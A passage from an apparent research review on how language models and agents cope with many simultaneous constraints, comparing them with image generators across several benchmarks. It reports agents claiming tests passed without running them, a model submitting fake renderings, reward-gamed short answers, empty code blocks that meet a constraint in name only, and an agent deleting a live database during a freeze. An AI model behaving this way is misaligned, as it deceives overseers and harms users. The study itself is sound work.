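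The data don't support Vasileva's further claim that the collapse comes from accumulation rather than interference. GPT-5.5 met 98.4% of constraints that appeared alone. If it had kept that rate, the product rule would give it an 88% chance of meeting eight together. Its rate per constraint fell to 80.2%, which gives 17%. Most of the predicted loss therefore comes from each constraint becoming harder to meet when others are present, which is one of the two kinds of interference seen with image prompts. The longer prompts didn't contain harder constraints on average, although a limited token budget may account for some of the decline.

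### Which constraints fail first

The success rate for writing an exact number of sentences was 100% when that was the only constraint and 54% across prompts of all lengths. For an exact number of paragraphs, the rate fell from 100% to 40%. The rates fell less for including required words (98% to 80%) and avoiding a forbidden word (98% to 90%). Relative to starting rates, success declined twice as fast on structural constraints as on lexical ones, which concern particular letters or words.

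This makes sense, because a required word needs only one suitable place, while the number of sentences depends on the whole answer and may change whenever the model adjusts something else. Counts and positions, which are among the harder atoms in pictures, also depend on more than one object. This resemblance suggests, but doesn't show, that the two kinds of model fail for the same reason.

Image generators and language models differ clearly on negation. Image generators often draw a red cup when the prompt asks for "a non-red cup", whereas language models followed a ban on a word better than any other constraint. A language model can avoid a word by choosing another one, and most words never come up anyway. Avoiding a letter was much harder, and models succeeded 47% of the time even when it was the only constraint.

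Many failures were near misses. Vasileva also gave partial credit, so an answer with 48 words instead of 50 scores 0.96 but still fails. For the rule that no word may appear twice, the average partial score was 79%, but only 28% of answers fully complied. For required words, the gap between the partial score and full compliance was 2 points. As more constraints were added, compliance tended to fall faster for constraints with larger gaps (a correlation of −0.58).

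Vasileva interprets the gap as the difference between understanding a constraint and keeping to it throughout the answer. That may be right for word counts, but the gap also depends on how each program calculates partial credit. If an essay completely ignored a ban on one letter, most of its letters would still count as correct. The banned-letter constraint is also an exception to the pattern, with a gap of 49 points and almost no decline.

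Models sometimes met a constraint in name only. When a prompt required blocks of computer code, 82% of the passing answers contained empty blocks.

### Planning, correcting and retrying

Vasileva tested three remedies, each on three models:

1. **Planning.** The model made a plan before writing. This had no consistent benefit over a control with the same token limit. GPT-5.5 fell below half at seven constraints with a plan and at eight without one.
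2. **Self-correction.** The model reviewed its own answer and revised it. This moved GPT-5.5's threshold from seven constraints to eight and raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's share of fully satisfied prompts by 11.5 points, but did nothing for Claude 4.7 Opus.
3. **Five tries.** A prompt counted as met if any of five answers satisfied everything. Claude 4.6 Opus's threshold moved from three constraints to five.

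The second and third remedies therefore raised the number of constraints met by one or two at most. The five tries also relied on a program that could identify correct answers, which an ordinary user may not have. Even so, they produced only about two-fifths of the gain that independent tries would have. Nearly all the answers were different, but they kept failing on the same prompts.

A larger token limit helped DeepSeek more than planning did, raising its threshold from three constraints to five. This suggests that reasoning itself may be useful even if an instruction to plan isn't. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B's share of fully satisfied tasks from 22.3% to 37.6%, although its answers grew from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000.

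### Constraints spread over a conversation

ComplexIF places constraints at different points in a conversation, and the final answer must meet them all. The part checked by programs has 1,245 tasks, each with four to ten user messages and one to three constraints from IFBench. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4% of these tasks.

On average, models fully satisfied 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Unlike in Vasileva's results, individual constraints didn't become harder to meet as more were added. The success rate for each stayed between 33% and 40%, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the whole decline comes from having to meet several at once.

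The task selection may hide some interference. The test includes only tasks for which a strong model met every constraint in at least one of eight tries. Adding constraints makes that filter stricter, so the remaining three-constraint tasks may contain unusually easy combinations. Three constraints may also be too few for crowding to matter.

The models met constraints from the first message as often as those from the last, so earlier instructions didn't seem to lose their effect. Longer conversations were no harder within the range tested.

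A second part of ComplexIF uses a judge model to check demands such as keeping a persona or writing for a certain audience. Models met 90.6% of these demands, but with almost seven per task, even the best model met all of them in only 76.5% of tasks. Changing the judge moved a model's score by about 7 points on average but hardly changed the ranking.

### Constraints attached to sections

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked models to write documents from an outline. Most constraints apply to a single section, so a prompt can ask for one section in German and another that mentions "tournament" at least three times. A document can have up to 80 constraints. Programs check some of them, and a judge model checks others, such as whether a section covers the right content.

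GPT-5.5 scored above 0.7 even at the heaviest loads, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano fell to between 0.2 and 0.5. LIFT gives partial credit, so a model can score well without producing many flawless documents. These scores are therefore compatible with Vasileva's.

Goldstein and colleagues also used LIFT to test for interference by keeping the number of constraints in a section the same and adding more elsewhere in the document. With each step up in load, the section's score fell by 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3, but by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano. Constraints in other sections therefore have little effect on strong models.

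The same models did worse when constraints applied to the whole document. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on documents with an outline and 0.71 on those without one, even though the documents without an outline had far fewer constraints. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer, all but one of the models compared still did significantly worse without an outline. Satisfying several rules in the same stretch of text seems to be harder than satisfying many in separate places. But the test's designers didn't check each task for contradictions, and rules that are compatible in different sections can conflict when they all apply to the same text.

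The judge model is also a weakness. People checked 305 of its decisions and considered 78 of the answers wrong. The judge had accepted 45 of those 78, so the real scores are probably lower.

### Where the figure of 80 rules comes from

Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* cites a finding by Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, that flawless answers practically disappear by 80 rules. Eliav asked five models to write a short essay following between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were always the same, including a word-count range, a required first word and an exact closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words. The table shows the percentage of essays that followed every rule.

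| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

Eliav's summary gives the rate of flawless essays at 80 rules as zero for every model, but the table implies that Gemini Flash wrote three and Qwen 27B wrote one, out of 160 essays each.

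Here too, multiplying the success rates for individual rules can't explain the whole decline. Given ten rules, Claude Sonnet 5 followed all of them 93.8% of the time. At the same reliability per rule, it would have followed all of 80 rules about 60% of the time, but none of its 160 essays did. Fitting dozens of required words into a short essay while avoiding dozens of others is probably hard in the same way as fitting many objects into one picture.

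No format was best for every model. Most did about equally well whether the rules were written as bullet points, plain text, prose or a table, but Qwen 35B did slightly better with plain text. Gemini Flash did much worse with prose and tables when given 40 or more rules. At 80 rules, its success rate on individual rules was 11 percentage points lower with prose than with plain text, and 15 points lower with a table. Moving the rules from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 5.

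In Kutomanov's own experiment, GPT-4o mini received a meaningless text and a list of rules, each replacing one word with another. With about 37 rules, it made 95% of the replacements correctly. That is the success rate for single replacements, so it doesn't mean that the model could apply all 37 rules without a mistake.

### Training on constraints a program can check

A program that checks constraints can also provide a reward for reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues trained language models this way with GRPO, the method that Flow-GRPO adapted for images. They used IFEval's constraints and 29 new types, none of which appear in IFBench.

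The training carried over to the new constraints. Scores for an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model, rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. Within IFBench, scores rose much more on constraints about words (from 7.0 to 48.1) than on counting (from 45.3 to 53.1).

Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on fewer, even though the test prompts had at most three. Training worked less well when it used different number ranges from the test, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20. Similarly, an image generator trained with Flow-GRPO did worse when prompts asked for more objects than it had seen in training.

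*VerIF* (2025) also found that training carried over to some constraint types outside the training set. Training on length, keywords, format, content and style improved most of IFEval's constraint types, though the types it covered improved more. The training combined programs with a judge model. Removing the programs lowered the IFEval score from 84.5 to 76.2, and removing the judge lowered it to 74.7.

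The reward has to give some credit for partial success. If a model meets each of eight constraints 41% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all eight in fewer than one answer in 1,000. Rewarding only those answers gives it almost nothing to learn from. Rewarding the share of constraints met avoids this, but two answers can get the same reward while failing different constraints.

*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) changes the prompt instead. If an essay meets every constraint except the ban on "e", the method removes the ban and treats the essay as a success for the remaining three, while keeping it as a failure for the original prompt. Because the two prompts differ only in the ban, the contrast shows the model which constraint it missed. Hindsight Twins uses a similar contrast to isolate an error in a picture.

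### What happens to the rest of the answer

Training a model only to satisfy constraints can make its answers worse. In one prompt from Pyatkin and colleagues' study, the question was how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and the response had to include certain words, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The trained model kept repeating the required words in bold and never answered the question.

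After training, the Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores for arithmetic and general knowledge changed much less. GPT-4.1 also preferred the model from before training when it was told to ignore the constraints and judge only how well answers handled the main task.

Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model for general quality. An answer that met constraints received a bonus if its quality score was high and a penalty if the score was low. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score, to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30, so most of the gain on new constraints was lost.

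Goldstein and colleagues saw the damage develop as they trained Qwen2.5-7B on Pyatkin and colleagues' 29 new constraint types. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of answers had fewer than 30 words and still earned a high reward, because the programs checked only whether answers met the constraints.

The paper's own training set, LIFT-Train, also rewards covering the requested content, and models trained on it kept giving long answers. The table shows each model's score out of 100 after 180 training steps. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench use judge models to check more varied instructions, and neither training set was modelled on these benchmarks.

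| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on checkable constraints only | Trained on LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Rewarding content prevented the sharp drop in answer length, but LIFT-Train's large gain hardly carried over to any other benchmark. The small changes on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench could be due to chance, so the shorter answers are better evidence of harm than the scores. Each kind of training mainly improved what its own reward measured, as with the rewards for Janus-Pro's pictures.

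## Agents on long tasks: what resembles the image case and what does not

Agents work through software tools, doing things such as searching, editing files and running programs. A user can therefore constrain how an agent works as well as what it delivers. For example, a user might limit an agent to five searches, but a reader can't tell from the finished answer whether it kept to that limit.

### Constraints on the work itself

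Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CCTU*, tested nine models on 200 tasks, each made up of questions to answer with the help of about nine tools. A task combined seven types of constraint on average, from four groups:

- Resources: a maximum number of tool calls, or of exchanges with the tools.
- Behaviour: rules about order, such as obtaining authorisation before reading certain data.
- Tools: using only the tools that exist and giving each one the right kind of input.
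- Response: the length, format and required content of the final answer.

A program checked every step. When a model broke a constraint, the program explained the violation and the model could usually try again. For six of the models, the table shows the percentage of tasks each solved with reasoning turned on.

| Model | Solved with no violation | Solved, allowing corrected violations |
|---|---|---|
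| GPT-5.2 | 18.2 | 24.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 34.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.5 | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.2 | 11.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.7 | 21.3 |

Every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 87%. No model solved even 20% of the tasks without a violation, partly because wrong answers also count as failures.

GPT-5.2 committed fewer violations than Claude Opus 4.6 but was worse at repairing them. Claude corrected 65% of its violations after feedback from the program, while o3 corrected only 19%.

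Models most often went wrong by making too many tool calls or leaving required content out of the final answer. Ye and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that training rewards models for eventually finishing a task by trial and error, which would teach them to ignore limits on the number of tries. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 kept to limits on particular tools more often, but it also exceeded the overall limit more often.

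### The same rule for fifty turns

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) measured how well models keep to a rule over a long conversation. They took constraints, such as avoiding pronouns, from real chats and simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. The models were mostly open, and none used tools. An answer counted as correct only if it met every constraint in force at that point.

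When there was a single constraint from the first turn, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first answer and the last. It fell by 38% with three constraints from the start, and by 63% when three were introduced one at a time. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, accuracy fell by up to 12%, 25% and 40% respectively.

The 63% figure overstates the effect of time, because those conversations began with one constraint and ended with three. But even once all three were in force, models did worse than when they had received all three at the start.

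Replacing an old constraint with a new one brought accuracy back to its original level. So the models could still follow a rule late in a long conversation, but they were worse at following one from many turns earlier. A reminder may therefore help. In MMMT-IF, an earlier test that Kutomanov describes, the share of requirements met rose 22 points when all of them were repeated at the end of the input.

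ComplexIF found no such decline, but its conversations had at most ten user messages, and it gave the tested models earlier replies written by strong models. In SEQUOR, each model continued from its own replies, so one lapse may have encouraged the next. Neither study tests that explanation.

### Written rules for working agents

Developers often give agents long lists of standing rules. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), the median project's instructions for agents are 818 words long, and 98% of the instruction sets contain at least one rule.

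*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) paired the standing instructions of 50 real agents with user requests, giving 707 prompts with an average of 11.9 constraints each. The best model, o1-mini, met 59.8% of the constraints, and no model met every constraint in more than 27.2% of the prompts. These models are old now, and the test scored a single response to each prompt, not a long run of work.

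Rules that apply only under some condition were especially hard, and o1-mini met 37.5% of them. For each of four models, Qi and colleagues took the rules it had failed, removed the "if" part and tested the model again. More than 30% of the failures disappeared, which suggests that the models had often misjudged whether the rule applied.

More recently, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole jobs in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*. They took 823 mandatory rules from the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects and had a language model write a small program to check compliance with each one. Agents then fixed 500 reported bugs and prepared the fixes for submission. The prompt told the agents where to find the project's rules and to look at them before starting.

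Between 75 and 94% of the fixes passed the project's tests, depending on the model and the agent software. But the agents broke 43% of the rules that applied, by the paper's main average. The paper also reports that successful fixes broke an average of 7.7 out of 22.6 applicable rules, or 34%. Both percentages may be somewhat too high or too low, because human reviewers accepted only 87% of the checking programs they sampled.

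Agents tried to fetch the rules in 29% of runs and obtained any of the text in 13%. Dang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the rules in a local file, and agents opened it 92% of the time. The table shows the percentage of applicable rules that agents followed, averaged over four models in one agent program, OpenHands.

| Kind of rule | Agent had to find the rules | Rules in a local file |
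|---|---|---|
| Programming style | 84.2 | 85.9 |
| Tests | 71.0 | 74.6 |
| Saving changes and describing them | 63.4 | 90.1 |
| Submitting the contribution | 39.6 | 58.9 |
| Use of AI, such as disclosing it | 20.6 | 30.7 |

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study with more favourable results. Agents generally followed a project's instruction files, though this didn't consistently help them solve more tasks. The results probably differ partly because agent software often loads such files automatically, whereas agents in the main version of Dang and colleagues' test had to look up the rules.

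### Work that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 complete freelance projects, such as animations, building designs and data analyses, which had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours. People compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

The best result was 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. It rose to 4.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 and then to 16.1% with Claude Fable 5 by July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on an update by the Center for AI Safety.

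The models got better, but the setup also changed. By July, a second agent was playing a demanding client that opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent faulty work back. Claude Fable 5 also had a higher spending limit, $150 per project instead of $50.

The index measures skill as well as adherence, since an animation can follow the brief and still look amateurish. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. Image checklists have the same weakness, so a picture can get full marks even if it includes an elephant nobody requested.

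High scores elsewhere don't guarantee usable work either. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

### Polished output that hides a missed goal

In the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings for a 3D modelling project. 新智元 reports that a judge could discover this only by examining the geometry in the model file. AI judges are poor at such checks, and they rated GPT-5.5's work overall almost three times too high.

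A research write-up could mislead in the same way. Suppose an agent has to invent a training method as good as an existing one. If it achieves only a small part of that method's gain but describes the result as a success, someone who reads only the write-up will think the agent met the goal.

### Four points of comparison

None of these agent studies compares its results with those from image generators in any detail. Vasileva comes closest, citing both *CCTU* and the image benchmark ConceptMix as evidence that combining demands is hard across media and tasks. The rest of the comparison below is an inference from separate results.

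Image generators and agents both meet many individual requirements but satisfy far fewer complete requests. Multiplying the success rates for individual requirements predicts whole-prompt accuracy to within about five percentage points for image generators, but greatly underestimates it for agents. In *AGENTIF*, prompts contain an average of 11.9 constraints, and o1-mini met 59.8% of constraints. If it met each one independently at that rate, it would fully satisfy 0.2% of prompts, but it satisfied 26.9%. Part of the gap arises because prompts differ in length and conditional rules count only when they apply. Failures probably also cluster in the harder prompts.

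Agents also have to keep a rule at every step. An agent that has a 99% chance of obeying a rule at each step, independently, gets through 50 steps without a lapse only about 60% of the time. Canaverde and colleagues found that the success rate at each turn also falls, which makes the results worse than a constant rate would. Image generation has no counterpart to this decline, since the whole prompt is available at every denoising step.

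**Partial compliance** is the closest match to the image case. A software fix can pass the tests but break a third of the project's rules, much as a generated picture can look good but include one bicycle too many. In both cases the system completes the main task but misses smaller requirements, so at a quick look it can seem to have done what the user wanted.

**Habits that override unusual requests.** Agents followed about 84% of the style rules whether or not they were given the list, probably because most of those rules describe how programmers already write. That result is weak evidence that agents follow instructions, just as a correct picture of a red stop sign doesn't show that the generator used the word "red". A better test is a rule that varies between projects. Django requires an issue number in the message describing a change, while Flask forbids one, so no single habit can satisfy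 both.

Agents' failure to follow rules about disclosing AI use may resemble image generators' trouble with a white stop sign, since such disclosures are presumably rare in the code that models learned from. But no one has traced this failure to training data. Agents can also trust instructions too much. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which two coding agents followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90% of choices when a one-sentence fix was not applied.

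Image generators and agents can both earn high scores for polished work that doesn't meet the specification. A reward model for general appeal can score a beautiful picture with the wrong count higher than a plainer, correct one, and an AI judge can accept a fake rendering. Software tests are more objective, but work can pass them and still fail a requirement they don't check. The two cases are less alike when an agent reports on its own work, because a picture is judged directly, while a research write-up may misdescribe the work it reports.

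### What an agent can do that a generator can't

An image generator with no language model around it receives a prompt and returns a picture. It can't look at the result, ask what the user meant or decide to start again. An agent can do all three, which helps it avoid some failures but also introduces new ones.

Inspecting and correcting their work helps agents. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate in *CCTU* more than doubled when corrected violations didn't count against it. Image systems such as EPIC get a similar benefit from checking and repairing pictures, but only because they add other models to the generator. An agent therefore resembles a complete image system much more closely than it resembles a generator alone.

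These tests provide less evidence about the effect of asking questions, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that needed interaction with people, and the conversations in *SEQUOR* contained no feedback. An agent that could ask "Should I mention that I used AI?" might avoid some of the failures, but it would first have to notice that the answer was unclear.

Agents also have to choose between instructions. About a quarter of the prompts in *AGENTIF* contain rules about other rules, such as which one to follow or which takes priority. Models did worst when they had to select one constraint and set another aside. An image prompt can contradict itself too, but nobody expects an image generator to rank instructions by who gave them, such as putting a system administrator's above a visitor's.

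Half of the violations that Dang and colleagues found in successful fixes occurred during the work, not in the finished contribution. One example is failing to run the tests before saving a change. A picture can't reveal this kind of violation, because a request for four bicycles sets no rules about the order in which to draw them.

Finally, an agent can misreport what it did. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes a study by Yang, He and Zhou in which some agents wrote that all tests passed without running a matching check. An image generator may draw the wrong number of bicycles, but it doesn't also tell the user that it counted them.

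### Unable, unaware or on another course

An agent may break a rule because it is unable to comply, because it never read the rule, because it read the rule and lost track of it, or because training favoured different behaviour. The failure looks the same in each case, so a researcher has to change something and see whether it disappears.

Dang and colleagues' second test does this for missing information. Putting the rules in a local file raised compliance on saving and describing changes from 63% to 90%, so the agents could mostly follow those rules but hadn't known them. Outside checks can also show ability. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that ContextCov, a system that turns written rules into checks outside the model, reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt.

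Failures to follow the rules on AI use are harder to explain. A sentence disclosing AI assistance is easy to write, and the agents nearly always had the rule available in the second test, yet they followed only about three in ten of these rules. Inability and ignorance therefore probably don't explain most of the failures, but this doesn't show that the agents chose to hide anything. The disclosure rule may have had little influence among many others, or models may have learned that contributions end without such a note. To separate these explanations, a researcher could make disclosure the only rule, repeat the rule just before submission, or vary whether disclosure would make the project less likely to accept the work.

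An image generator can also depart from a request even when it is able to follow it. Training on a flawed score can make it fill pictures with sunsets that nobody requested, even though it can draw other skies. This is a useful model of an agent whose training favours finishing the task over staying within a limit. The generator can add the sunsets without representing the user's rule and then acting against it.

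The image case can't model misbehaviour that depends on such a representation, or on knowledge of who is watching. This includes lying about completed work, hiding a violation from a checker, resisting correction, and behaving well only when a check seems likely. It is also a poor guide to actions beyond an agent's authority. Dang and colleagues mention an agent that deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes that the person in charge had explicitly ordered.

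### The best case for the comparison, and against it

Apart from Vasileva's brief parallel, none of these works argues either side, so both arguments here are inferences.

The comparison between agents and image generators is strongest for measurement and training, because there it doesn't depend on both failing for the same internal reason. Any system that has to meet many demands can score well on average and still rarely satisfy a whole request. Any score that omits some quality can rise while that quality gets worse. Language models trained only on checkable constraints began to write very short answers, much as image generators trained on a detector's score drew emptier backgrounds.

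Pictures also make these problems cheap to study, and the five tests for telling repair from concealment would apply to agents with little change.

The argument against the comparison is that the most worrying failures of agents have no counterpart in image generation. A researcher who had studied only image generators would check the final product and miss the half of the violations that occurred along the way. They might also treat a false report as just another inaccuracy, even though it undermines the evidence people use to find the other failures. The remedies differ as well. Reminders, feedback and access to the rules help agents because they are often already able to follow the rules, while a generator that can't arrange twenty objects needs something else to arrange them.

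This objection may become stronger as agents improve. When the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, most failures were probably due to inability. As agents complete more projects, inability presumably explains fewer failures, and a larger share of the remaining failures could come from agents that were able to do what the client wanted but did something else.
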